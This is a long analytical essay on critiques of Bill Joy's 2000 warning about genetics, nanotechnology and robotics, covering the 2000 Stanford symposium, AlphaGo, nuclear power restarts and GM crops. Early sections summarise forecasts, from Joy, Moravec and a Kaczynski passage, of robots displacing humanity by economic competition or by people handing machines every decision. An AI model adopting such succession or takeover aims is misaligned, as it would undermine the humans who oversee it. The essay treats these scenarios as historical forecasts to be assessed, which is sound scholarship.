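# Sociotechnical and technologist critiques of the technological doom forecasts of 2000

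## The forecasts of 2000 and two kinds of reply

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, the American computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) could cause human extinction. He proposed that scientists stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Some critics accepted the danger but rejected the proposal, while others rejected the forecast itself, on two different grounds. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), argued that Joy had left out the institutions that steer and slow technology. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, argued that software was too poor to produce the machines Joy feared.

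Joy's career made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He had created much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, cofounded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and become its chief scientist, and helped design three microprocessor architectures. He dated his unease to a conversation with Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, expected people to merge with intelligent robots and gave Joy part of a forthcoming book on the subject.

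### The forecast as a chain of steps

Joy did not number his argument about robots, but it has a clear order:

1. Computing power keeps growing at the pace of Moore's law for another 30 years.
2. By 2030 manufacturers can build, in quantity, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.
3. That is enough for human-level computing, so an intelligent robot becomes possible.
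4. From there it is "only a small step" to a "robot species", meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves.
5. The robot species displaces humanity.

Moore's law is a pattern observed in the chip industry. *Introductory essay* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) defines it strictly as the doubling of the number of components on a state-of-the-art chip in a fixed period, originally a year and by the late 1990s 18 months. Most people, including Joy, use the term more loosely to mean that the computing power available at a given cost doubles every one to two years. Joy's figure of a million follows from doubling every 18 months, which gives 20 doublings in 30 years, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The result is very sensitive to the period, since doubling every two years gives only about 33,000 and doubling every year gives about a billion.

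Until 1999, Joy had expected physical limits to interrupt this growth around 2010. He changed his mind when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules replace etched transistors, had become practical. Even the step in the argument with the best track record therefore depended on a technology that was not yet commercially proven.

The move from computing power to intelligence has much less support. Joy assumed that the hardware would be sufficient and said little about who would write the programs, though he conceded in passing that existing software was fragile. On the "small step" to a robot species, he warned that the last stage in proving a technology need not be as large and hard as it was for the atomic bomb, and that a breakthrough to self-replication could come suddenly. These possibilities are a reason to worry, but they give little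 reason to think the step would be small.

Joy drew on Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, to describe how robots could displace humanity. Moravec compared robots to the North American mammals that wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years of the two continents joining. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Joy also took seriously a gentler route, from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In that scenario, people hand over one decision after another because the machines make better ones, until switching them off would amount to suicide, though the machines never seize power.

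### Why robots belonged with genes and nanobots

Joy put robots in the same class as engineered organisms and nanobots (robots of molecular size) because he thought all of them could copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. He had worked on computer networks for 25 years, where runaway copying could take down a machine or a service, and he expected the same process to do far worse in the physical world.

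In genetics, Joy feared an engineered plague, released by accident or by an army or terrorist. In nanotechnology, he feared "gray goo", a scenario described by the engineer Eric Drexler in which tough artificial replicators outcompete natural bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Joy thought the breakthrough that would make this possible, a device that assembles products molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years.

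Joy believed that wide access to GNR made self-replication more dangerous. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely held secrets, but he thought knowledge alone would let small groups misuse GNR, and that companies chasing profits would spread that knowledge. Only his robot scenario depends on machine intelligence, however. Pathogens already copy themselves, and gray goo would have little or no intelligence. Arguing that machines won't become intelligent therefore leaves much of Joy's warning unanswered.

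Joy thought defensive shields would either not work or be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop, so he proposed relinquishment. This meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American abandonment of biological weapons. He also called for verification on an unprecedented scale and a code of conduct for scientists resembling the Hippocratic oath.

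### What the optimists shared with Joy

Kurzweil and Moravec agreed with Joy that exponential growth in computing would bring intelligent machines, and roughly agreed with him about when. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) reported that he often ended up defending Joy in public when other commentators called the scenarios infeasible. He thought the rate of progress was rising and that these sceptics wrongly assumed it would stay constant.

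He estimated that the rate of major technical shifts doubles every decade, and concluded that the 21st century would bring some 20,000 years' worth of progress at the old pace. (Ten decades, each twice as fast as the one before, give 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years.) This estimate requires the doubling to continue for the whole century. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) built a general theory on the same idea, with Moore's law as only one instance of it.

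Unlike Joy, Kurzweil welcomed this prospect and looked forward to near immortality through union with machines. They differed less in their estimates of the danger than in their mood, since Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through", which leaves room for a very large chance of failure. He also thought broad relinquishment futile. He saw nanotechnology as the inevitable result of a trend toward miniaturisation across all technology, and thought a ban would drive the work underground, to people with fewer scruples. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building devices that can replicate in a natural environment.

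Moravec is harder to place because, in the passages Joy quoted, he expected robots to eventually succeed humanity but treated this as a transition to manage more than a disaster to prevent. Governments could tax the robot industries and use the proceeds to keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while, and could pass laws requiring the robots to be "nice". In Moravec's forecast, these measures would only delay the succession. Joy called the prospect a textbook dystopia.

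### Technological determinism and the sociotechnical view

Brown and Duguid saw one habit of thought behind both the cheering and the alarm, and they called it technological determinism: the belief that technology will determine social outcomes, so that a forecaster need only look at the technology. The term actually covers two claims. One is that technology develops along a path of its own, whatever the society around it wants. The other is that technology, once it arrives, fixes what happens to society. Thirty more years of Moore's law, taken as given, is a claim about the path. The displacement of humans by superior robots is a claim about the outcome. (Whether Joy, who after all wanted people to change course, really held either belief is a separate dispute.)

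A person can accept one claim and deny the other. Someone might think faster chips are almost inevitable and still expect two countries to use them very differently. Someone else might think societies choose their technologies freely but must then live with the consequences for a century.

MacKenzie and Wajcman judged the two claims separately and were less critical of the one about outcomes. Their example is the historian Lynn White's argument that the stirrup led to feudalism. In White's account, the stirrup made mounted shock combat possible by letting a rider strike hard without falling off. Because horses, armour and training were expensive, a society that wanted such fighters had to give them land. But the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, so it was at most one cause among several. MacKenzie and Wajcman concluded that technology affects how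 people live together but does not determine it.

They rejected the claim about the path more firmly. The German chemical firm I. G. Farben learned to combine chemicals with hydrogen under high pressure, and went from making ammonia to wood alcohol to gasoline from coal. The American firm Du Pont adopted the processes for ammonia and wood alcohol but did not go on to gasoline, so the progression was less natural than it looks. The German state wanted wartime independence from foreign raw materials, while Du Pont worked in a very different environment. A smooth curve on a graph can hide much of this history, and that of the microchip, where military support carried semiconductor electronics through years when the devices were worse, by most commercial standards, than the valves they would replace.

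The sociotechnical view grew out of such cases as an alternative. It holds that technology and society shape each other, so nobody can forecast either alone. Brown and Duguid pointed to two literatures behind it. One came from historians and sociologists, and an early landmark was *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, edited by Bijker, Hughes and Pinch (1987), whose thirteen essays range from medieval galleys to missile systems. *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* (Zachary, 2014) explains that the editors used "socially constructed" to mean that institutions, politics, economics and culture shape technology and that technology shapes them in return, though the phrase can suggest that machines are a matter of opinion.

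Two of the editors, Pinch and Bijker, had already set out part of the method in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They used the history of the bicycle to develop the idea of "interpretative flexibility", meaning that different social groups can understand the same machine differently and can even disagree about whether it works. The third editor, the historian Thomas Hughes, studied whole systems. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he argued that engineers have to master social, political and economic factors as well as technical ones.

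His study of Thomas Edison's light bulb, which MacKenzie and Wajcman retell, shows that those factors can influence even the details of a design, in this case the electrical resistance of the filament. Edison had to sell electric light for no more than the price of gas light. Copper wire was a major cost, and wires that carry less current need less copper. Power is voltage times current, so to keep the light bright on a small current Edison needed a high voltage, and therefore a filament with high resistance.

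The other literature came from economics. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) asked why computer keyboards still had a layout from the age of typewriters. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had developed a layout close to it by 1873 while trying to stop the type bars from jamming. By the 1880s rival machines had solved the jamming problem, and at the start of that decade the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Then touch typing appeared, and it was adapted to QWERTY from the start. Firms wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that firms owned. Retraining a typist was expensive and changing a keyboard was cheap, so rival manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

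David compared this to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue. Each ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red next time rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. In a stronger version, where the advantage of being ahead grows without limit, one colour's share is certain to approach 100 percent, but which colour depends on chance in the early draws. Economists call such a process path-dependent.

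David went further and said the industry had settled on "the wrong system". The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this, and MacKenzie and Wajcman agreed with them that the evidence for a better layout was ambiguous at best. The point about forecasting still holds, because a person who knew everything about typewriters in 1880 but nothing about how typists would train could not have predicted which layout would win.

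### Two critiques that do not need each other

Brown and Duguid applied this way of thinking to Joy, who had written that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes." They replied that he could not see the brakes because he was looking only at the technology, a habit they called tunnel vision. The brakes were laws, protests, markets, professions and other social institutions that slow or redirect a technology. In a shorter reply, they recalled the early forecasts of nuclear power. Enthusiasts had promised a reactor in every home, pessimists had expected apocalypse, and each side had waited for the chance to say it had been right.

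Lanier, who worked in computing himself, argued in "One Half a Manifesto" that hardware might well improve as fast as Joy said, but that large programs broke too easily for anyone to build a runaway robot with them. He was not hostile to computers. In his reply to Lanier, "One Half of an Argument", Kurzweil acknowledged that they were both enthusiastic about what communication technology could do for people.

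The objections strike the chain of steps in different places. Lanier's falls between the million-fold computer and the intelligent robot. Brown and Duguid's main argument applies wherever people have a say: in what gets funded, in what the law permits, and in whether anyone lets a machine loose. (They had technical doubts about robots too, so the two camps overlapped, but their case about institutions does not depend on those doubts.)

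If software stays as bad as Lanier said, there will be no robot species by 2030, even if every legislature ignores the matter for 30 years. If software becomes very good, Lanier's objection no longer applies, but Brown and Duguid's does, because regulators, courts and customers can hold back a machine that works well. If they fail to do so, both critiques are wrong. An engineered plague needs no clever software, so Lanier's argument gives no reason to worry less about one, though Brown and Duguid's still might.

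The two kinds of reply also differ in whether people need to act. If the machines cannot work, nobody does. Brown and Duguid's prediction, as they said themselves, comes true only if society takes the steps that would prove Joy wrong. A peaceful 2030 would therefore not show which critics had been right without evidence of whether institutions had restrained capable machines or no such machines had existed.

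## The Stanford symposium of April 2000: faster hardware, same software

On 1 April 2000, weeks after Joy's essay came out, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil and Moravec had each published a book in 1999 forecasting that computers would overtake people within the century. According to the announcement that Leitl (2000) forwarded to a mailing list, both were main speakers, along with Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which solve problems by breeding better and better candidate solutions. Four others joined the panel: the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the radio astronomer Frank Drake and John Koza, who had extended Holland's idea to breed whole computer programs.

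Several people in the audience wrote up the afternoon from memory, and their accounts sometimes conflict. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) put the crowd at 700 to 800. The most detailed account of Holland's talk is in csy's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, a short piece for the technology site Slashdot. The piece also noted that the microphones kept failing.

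Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel. Linksvayer (2000) explained in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* that Hofstadter had invited nobody who believed intelligence requires a biological brain, and that he was more interested in who "we" would be a century later than in whether machines could think. The speakers' agreement that intelligent machines were possible is therefore no evidence of what experts in general believed. But Holland's and Koza's doubts are more interesting because both men accepted the enthusiasts' premise and had spent years getting programs to improve by themselves.

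Linksvayer heard two debates at once. One was about relinquishment, which Joy defended and Merkle and Moravec opposed. Joy, as Linksvayer remembered it, put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. Merkle first wanted more research into whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured, and Merkle said he wasn't sure. The other debate was about how soon machines would match people. Kurzweil and Moravec expected it to happen quickly, while Holland and Koza expected a long wait.

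Kelly doubted that robots would replace people, quickly or slowly. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that replacement is rare in nature, despite Moravec's example of the marsupials, because a new species can more easily make a new niche than take an occupied one.

### Holland's objection

Kurzweil and Moravec both measured progress toward intelligence mainly in computing power. According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Kurzweil expected that by 2050 a $1,000 computer would have at least the power of all human brains combined. In the same notes, Moravec expected early household robots to run at about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), which he equated with the intelligence of a guppy.

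According to csy's report, Holland replied that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law." He thought intelligent machines would come eventually, but not by 2100. Kurzweil had told the audience that something like Moore's law applied to software too. Linksvayer recalled that when Holland asked about this, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Kurzweil did later give figures for software productivity in his reply to Lanier.

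Holland also asked Joy, who had worked on Unix, how much progress operating systems had made in the previous 30 years. At the pace Joy assumed, hardware had already improved as much in those years as he forecast for the next 30, so there was a record of what such a gain does for at least one kind of software. According to csy, Joy answered that "the function of an operating system is fixed." Davis (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, instead remembered Hofstadter asking whether software was adequate for machine intelligence, and Joy joking, in effect, that operating systems had become a bigger pile of the same rubbish.

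The answer in csy's version is a reasonable defence of operating systems, since nobody needs a smarter file manager, but it doesn't help Joy's forecast much. The forecast needed faster hardware to bring new abilities, and in this case from Joy's own field, it mostly hadn't. Lanier went further later that year in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, describing a "reverse Moore's Law" by which software grows slower and more bloated as processors improve. However, one kind of program is limited evidence. Speech recognition would have been a better test because its function was far from fixed.

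Someone in the audience separated the two obstacles more neatly by asking whether a computer of 2000 could run an intelligent program that people had learned to write 100 years later. Kurzweil and Moravec both seemed to think it could not, for lack of storage and speed. Linksvayer accepted the point about storage but could not see why a slow computer wouldn't just give a slow intelligence. If Linksvayer was right, then, storage aside, people in 2000 lacked only the knowledge of what to write. Another member of the audience mentioned a robot that walked with only twelve transistors and analogue feedback, while robots run by far more powerful digital computers struggled to walk.

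Holland thought the missing knowledge was theory. He compared machine intelligence to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without, in his view, a good enough theory to make it work. He also said that predictions 30 years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them, but Gordon Moore's 1975 forecast is a counterexample. Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, slowed his forecast that year to a doubling of components every two years, and extending that line to 2005 would have given a fairly accurate prediction. His original 1965 forecast of a doubling every year fits Holland's rule better, because extending it to 1995 gives a figure too high by a factor of a thousand or more. A worse problem for Holland is that the rule also applies to his own prediction. He had no strong theory of intelligence either, so he had no better basis for ruling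 out success by 2100 than Kurzweil had for expecting it well before then. The rule supports a very wide range of dates.

### What a millionfold gain in speed buys

Holland illustrated his point with the board game Go. According to csy, he said Go has about 10³⁰ times as many positions as chess, and that adding a few rows and columns to the board would cancel the gains from faster computers.

The figure is much too low, whether the error was Holland's or csy's. In 2016 the computer scientist John Tromp finished an exact count of the legal Go positions on the standard 19-by-19 board and found about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰. He estimates that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴. Go has more than 10¹²⁵ times as many positions as chess, so the correction strengthens Holland's argument.

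His remark about rows and columns holds up too. Each point on the board is empty, black or white. Going from 19 by 19 to 20 by 20 adds 39 points, which multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 3³⁹, or about 4 × 10¹⁸. Some arrangements break the rules, but that barely changes the ratio. At one doubling every 18 months, computing power would take about 93 years to grow by the same factor.

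A game with a large number of positions can still be easy, though. In Nim, where players take objects from heaps, a simple formula gives the best move however big the heaps are. The number of positions matters only when a program has to search through them, and the question then is how much further ahead it could search on a faster machine.

Suppose a player has b legal moves on each turn. A program that examines every line of play d moves deep must look at about bᵈ positions, counting each player's turn as one move. On a machine a million times faster, it can look x moves further in the same time, where bˣ = 1,000,000. Therefore

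x = log(1,000,000) / log(b).

Thirty years of Moore's law would let a chess program that searches every possible move look about 3.9 moves further ahead, since a player has about 35 legal moves per turn. The gain in Go would be only about 2.5 moves, because there are about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game commonly lasts more than 150 moves.

Holland's example correctly shows that speed alone does little against a problem that grows exponentially, but the example has two limits. First, a few extra moves can matter a great deal. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second. Second, the calculation holds only if the search method stays the same. Chess programs had long used alpha-beta pruning, which skips any line that a sensible opponent would never allow. It gives the same answer as the full search and, at best, examines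 only about the square root of the number of positions. In that best case, a program can search twice as deep, and the extra depth gained from the faster machine also doubles, to 7.8 moves in chess and 5 in Go.

### Koza's brain-second

Koza's objection was about hardware. In genetic programming, a computer generates a population of random programs, scores each on a task, recombines parts of the best ones and repeats this for many generations. Koza had used the method to evolve circuit designs that people had already patented. He thought that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would take much more computing power.

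According to Kaplan's notes, Koza took the brain to have about 10¹² connections, each able to process information in about a millisecond. That gives 10¹² × 1,000, or 10¹⁵ operations in a second, which he called a "brain-second". His experiments had begun to match human results when they used between one and three brain-seconds. Linksvayer instead understood that Koza's programs had needed 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary PC, to learn something a brain might do in a second. Neither version is precise, and the number of connections looks low, since neuroscientists usually estimate 10¹⁴ or more.

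A hypothetical case shows why evolution would take so much computation. If 1,000 candidate minds each run for one day, so that their abilities can show, and this is repeated for 1,000 generations, the total is a million days of brain activity. That would take about 2,700 years on a machine that matches one brain, but a single day on a machine a million times faster. Moore's law steadily shortens this time because the number of operations is fixed, whereas each further move of look-ahead in Go multiplies the number of operations by another 250.

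People on the mailing list saw this within days. *RE: Hofstadter Symposium* (Bradbury, 2000) quotes a message in which Billy Brown pointed out that engineers were already building a machine to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, for perhaps $100 million, and guessed that AI researchers would be able to afford such power in a decade or so. He was right that it would get cheaper. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about that many low-precision operations each second and sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Linksvayer, following a remark by Kurzweil about speech recognition, added that a program only has to learn a skill once, because anyone can then copy the program.

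### AlphaGo and Holland's example

Holland was still using Go as an example six years later. In *An Interview with John Holland*, Husbands asked him in May 2006 whether the field's progress had surprised him. Holland said he had expected far more by then and that there was still no decent Go program. Deep Blue did not impress him, because it used no pattern recognition. He thought such problems needed something roughly like the human ability to recognise patterns and learn from them. In the early 1950s he had worked on simulated neural networks at IBM, while Arthur Samuel used the same machine to teach a program to improve at checkers. Holland believed the field had held itself back by neglecting that kind of work.

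Holland died in August 2015. The following March, AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, and won four. Inflection Point's *Future Shock*, a blog post published mid-match, took AlphaGo's first two wins as a sign that progress was becoming harder to predict, with software and specialised designs counting for more as Moore's law slowed.

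DeepMind built AlphaGo around two neural networks rather than a faster version of the exhaustive search. Its engineers trained the first on 30 million positions from the games of strong human players, until it could predict the human's next move 57 percent of the time. They improved this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, then used positions from millions of these games to train the second network to estimate from the board alone who would win. During a game, AlphaGo explored lines of play that began with moves the first network rated likely. It evaluated the resulting positions by combining the second network's estimate with the results of quick simulated games.

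The first network makes the search narrower, and the second makes it shallower because the program can roughly estimate what a line is worth without playing it out. Suppose only five of the 250 moves in each position deserve attention. Searching all 250 to a depth of four means examining about 4 billion positions. Searching only those five, the program could reach a depth of almost 14 by examining the same number of positions. DeepMind reported that in an earlier match, against the European champion Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

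So Go was no longer an example of something computers could not do, and success had taken roughly what Holland had said it would. The enthusiasts were partly right too. Neural networks were as old as Holland's career, but training AlphaGo's kept 50 graphics processors busy for weeks, which would not have been feasible in 2000. Faster hardware had made a better method practical. The method then improved without further gains in hardware. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned from no human games, won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee, using four of Google's specialised chips where that version had used 48.

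Holland's demand for theory looks weaker after this. DeepMind had no strong theory of intelligence, and nobody could have worked out in advance how good the networks' judgement would be. The engineers found out by training them. Training was a route to intelligent behaviour that the comparison with fusion had left out, and it makes the lack of a theory in 2000 a poor reason to expect a wait of more than a century.

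Another of Holland's points held up better after the match. He had told the audience that with genetic algorithms it is often unclear how to score the candidates or what environment to train them in. Go has neither problem, because the rules determine who wins and a computer can train by playing itself millions of times. Both difficulties remain for the problems a lizard faces, which Holland thought were much harder than chess or Go.

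## Brown and Duguid: how society slows technology

John Seely Brown was chief scientist of the Xerox Corporation and director of its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where engineers had developed much of what became the personal computer. Paul Duguid, a consultant at PARC, worked in social and cultural studies in education at the University of California, Berkeley. They knew some of the disputed technology firsthand because Drexler and Merkle had worked with them at PARC on software for designing and simulating molecule-sized machines.

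Brown and Duguid answered Joy twice. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* appeared on 13 April 2000 in *The Industry Standard*, a magazine about the internet business, and is only a few pages long. *Don't Count Society Out*, a book chapter from 2001, keeps nearly all of the article's argument and is several times as long. The chapter contains most of the evidence, a long answer to Joy on self-replication, and a call for new institutions. By 2001 Brown and Duguid also worried that people who overestimate a danger can do serious harm in fighting it, a concern they had not raised in the article.

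### One logic behind hope and fear

*Wired* had been enthusiastic about everything digital for most of a decade before it published Joy's essay. Brown and Duguid thought the essay was less of a turn than it seemed, because the earlier euphoria and the new despair rested on the same technological determinism. They compared the digital enthusiasts to investors who had just learned that technology shares can fall and who went almost directly from one mood to the other.

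This helps explain why Joy and Kurzweil agreed about so much, but it doesn't show that either was wrong, since a shared premise can be true. The critics needed evidence that forecasts made this way fail.

Brown and Duguid drew some of their evidence from "endism", their name for the habit of announcing that a new technology will end some old way of doing things. Pundits had predicted the end of the book, the library, the city, the business corporation, the nation-state and distance, and Joy's title added humanity to the list. Brown and Duguid singled out one prediction that could be checked against official statistics: that the internet would let people leave their offices and work for themselves in an "electronic cottage". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, the first years in which large numbers of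 people were online. It was the first fall over any five-year span since 1960.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Bureau's standard count leaves out people who have incorporated their own businesses, and the late 1990s were a boom, when good jobs were easy to find. Five years is also a short time to test a change as large as the one the pundits predicted. The move to working from home did partly happen later, and Americans now spend roughly a quarter of their paid working days at home. But most of those who work at home are still employees, and the shift came in the spring of 2020, when governments closed offices to slow a pandemic. Laptops, broadband and video calls had been around for years by then, so someone forecasting from the technology alone would have missed both the date and the cause.

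Endism is not always wrong, though. The pundits also predicted the end of the newspaper, and American newspapers cut more than half of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020.

Brown and Duguid joked about the forecasters' "6-D lenses", named for six of their favourite words beginning with "de-" or "di-": demassification, decentralisation, disintermediation (cutting out the middleman), despacialisation, disaggregation and demarketisation. Each word describes an observed trend, and the mistake was to follow one trend to its limit while ignoring opposing forces. In 2000 some firms were getting smaller, which suggested an economy of lone entrepreneurs, but others were merging into giants. Communication had become so cheap that distance should hardly have mattered, yet the people who had made it cheap were crowding into Silicon Valley.

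Brown and Duguid called their sociotechnical view "co-evolution" and illustrated it with the PalmPilot organiser and Nintendo's Game Boy, which beat more complicated rivals because they were simple to use. Their popularity then made them even easier to use, because anyone who got stuck could usually find a friend who knew the answer. Engineers who thought only about the machine tended to produce gadgets that were simple in theory but maddening to use. Brown and Duguid called this failing "tunnel design", to match the forecasters' tunnel vision.

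The idea that technology and society co-evolve doesn't specify how fast each changes. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had also used the term "co-evolution", but he thought technology had lately been "erupting" while society fell behind. In a note to the chapter, Brown and Duguid objected that this view assumes technology has an internal logic independent of society. But the view doesn't require that assumption. A legislature can pay for the research behind a product and still take ten years to regulate it, so technology and society can shape each other at very different speeds. The objection matters because Joy's complaint was largely about speed.

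### Nuclear power: from household uranium to Three Mile Island

In July 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, told readers of *Collier's* magazine that uranium-235 would soon heat and light their homes. A power plant the size of a typewriter would run the family car, though the family would prefer its nuclear rocket for most journeys. Energy would be so cheap and widely available that class, cities and nations would disappear. Langer conceded that nobody had worked this out yet, but thought only "difficulties of detail" remained.

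Brown and Duguid used Langer to illustrate a habit they called counting "1, 2, 3 . . . one million", in which forecasters see the first steps and treat all the others as more of the same. A 1945 book discussed how manufacturers would replace America's 30 million cars within a few years, though no one had yet built a nuclear car engine. Brown and Duguid describe Langer as striding from the bomb to the uranium-powered house, but he was writing five years before the bomb and more than two years before the first reactor, so he had even less to go on than they suggest.

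Langer's forecast is also a poor example of society's power to slow technology, because physics rather than protest ruled out nuclear cars. A reactor gives off deadly radiation, and enough shielding to stop it weighs many tons. It was possible to predict this failure without sociology. Langer's colleague Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that built the bomb, wrote in 1945 that he did not expect nuclear units to run cars or aeroplanes.

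Large nuclear power stations make a better test because they worked. According to Brown and Duguid, experts in 1974 expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. The figure of 4,000 is suspiciously high, since a large reactor of that generation produces about a gigawatt and all the power stations in the United States had a combined capacity of only about 800 gigawatts in 2000. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission was predicting about 1,000 American reactors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency expected about 4,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide, so somebody may have confused the two forecasts. Even 1,000 reactors would have been about ten times the actual number.

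Brown and Duguid wrote that environmentalists, protesters, concerned scientists, the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, regulators and antiproliferation treaties together "slowed the nuclear juggernaut to a crawl". In the chapter they added tight budgets, military interests and the rival interests of gas and coal producers to this list. They also mentioned that envy had helped nuclear power spread, since many countries had adopted it mainly because others had it.

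Economic conditions deserve some of the credit that protesters get for slowing nuclear power in the United States. American utilities had all but stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which partly melted the core of Unit 2 in March 1979. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. Demand for electricity had grown much more slowly since the oil crisis of 1973, borrowing was expensive, and construction ran years late. Regulation and lawsuits contributed to the delays, though economists still argue about how much. Brown and Duguid could fairly reply that they count markets among the social forces too, but markets restrain a technology only until prices change.

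The owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 closed it in 2019 because it was losing money. Prices have since changed, and Constellation Energy now plans to restart the 835-megawatt reactor as the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft has agreed to buy its electricity for 20 years. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that the project has a $1 billion federal loan and that the regulator found in September that the restart would have no significant environmental impact. The plant still needs approval for an exemption and three changes to its licence.

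The Palisades reactor in Michigan, which closed in 2022, is further along. Holtec took it over to dismantle it, then decided to restart it. According to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), workers had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies by 30 November, although one had tilted over in September. The reactor was not yet generating power, but it is set to be the first in the United States to return to service after closing for decommissioning.

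Public unease persists. The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026) covers a July meeting about emergency planning and environmental reviews, where federal officials said the plant was on track to produce electricity by the middle of 2027. Acharya (2026), in *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, gave the company's target as the end of 2027.

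"A crawl" is still about right for nuclear power worldwide. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), an industry publication, gives a record output of 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1 percent more than the year before and around 9 percent of the world's electricity. Brinkman (2025), writing for an antinuclear group in *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025 Nuclear energy worldwide in decline*, reported the same share, down from a peak of 17.5 percent in 1996. Green (2026), another campaigner against nuclear power, reported that four reactors started up in 2025 and seven closed, while construction began on eleven. Crane and Palisades together would add about half a percent to the world's nuclear output.

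The two restarts are more important as evidence about the social forces that slow technology. The US government, which Brown and Duguid counted among the forces that slowed nuclear power, is now lending money to undo a closure. Their idea of co-evolution allows for this, since they wrote that technology and society can each drive, restrain or accelerate the other. But a forecaster cannot use a theory that allows for all of these outcomes to predict which one will occur, so the theory is more useful for criticising forecasts than for making them.

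### Genetically modified crops: a brake that held in some places

Genetically modified (GM) crops were more recent evidence, because public opinion was turning against them while Brown and Duguid were writing. In early 1999 the big chemical and agricultural companies seemed to face few obstacles. A year later consumers were boycotting GM food, Cargill faced protests against its patents, and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, which would have stopped farmers from saving seed for the next year.

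By the time of the chapter, the StarLink affair had also begun. StarLink was a GM maize that American regulators had approved only as animal feed, but in 2000 it turned up in human food. The grain company Archer Daniels Midland rejected carloads that might contain traces of it, and some farmers uprooted their crops, fearing buyers would reject them too. Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink and, according to Brown and Duguid, was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination. One disappointed supporter told the *New York Times* that food biotech was "dead".

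Farmers were meanwhile planting more GM crops than ever. James (2001), in *Global Review of Commercialized Transgenic Crops*, estimated that the crops covered 52.6 million hectares in 2001, up from 1.7 million in 1996. James chaired ISAAA, an organisation that promotes such crops, but his estimates do show a slowdown. Growth fell from 44 percent in 1999 to 11 percent in 2000, then recovered to 19 percent in 2001, the year Brown and Duguid described the industry as facing "a significant uphill drive".

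Both pictures were accurate, but for different places. Four countries (the United States, Argentina, Canada and China) grew 99 percent of the world's GM crops in 2001, and the United States alone grew 68 percent. The protests mostly affected Europe, and farmers elsewhere kept growing them.

By 2025 the global area of GM crops had reached a record 216 million hectares, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. That is about four times the area in 2001 and roughly a seventh of the world's cropland. Brazil grew 70 million hectares of GM crops, whereas in 2001 regulatory disputes were still holding up its first approved GM soybeans. China's area rose by 79 percent in one year as farmers took up GM maize and soybeans.

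The area planted with genetically modified crops was 52.6 million hectares in 2001 and has since grown by an average of about 6 percent a year. Extending the trends of 2001 would have given the wrong answer either way. If growth had stayed at 19 percent for 24 years, the area would now be about 3.4 billion hectares, more than twice all the cropland on Earth. It would be close to zero if food biotech had really been dead.

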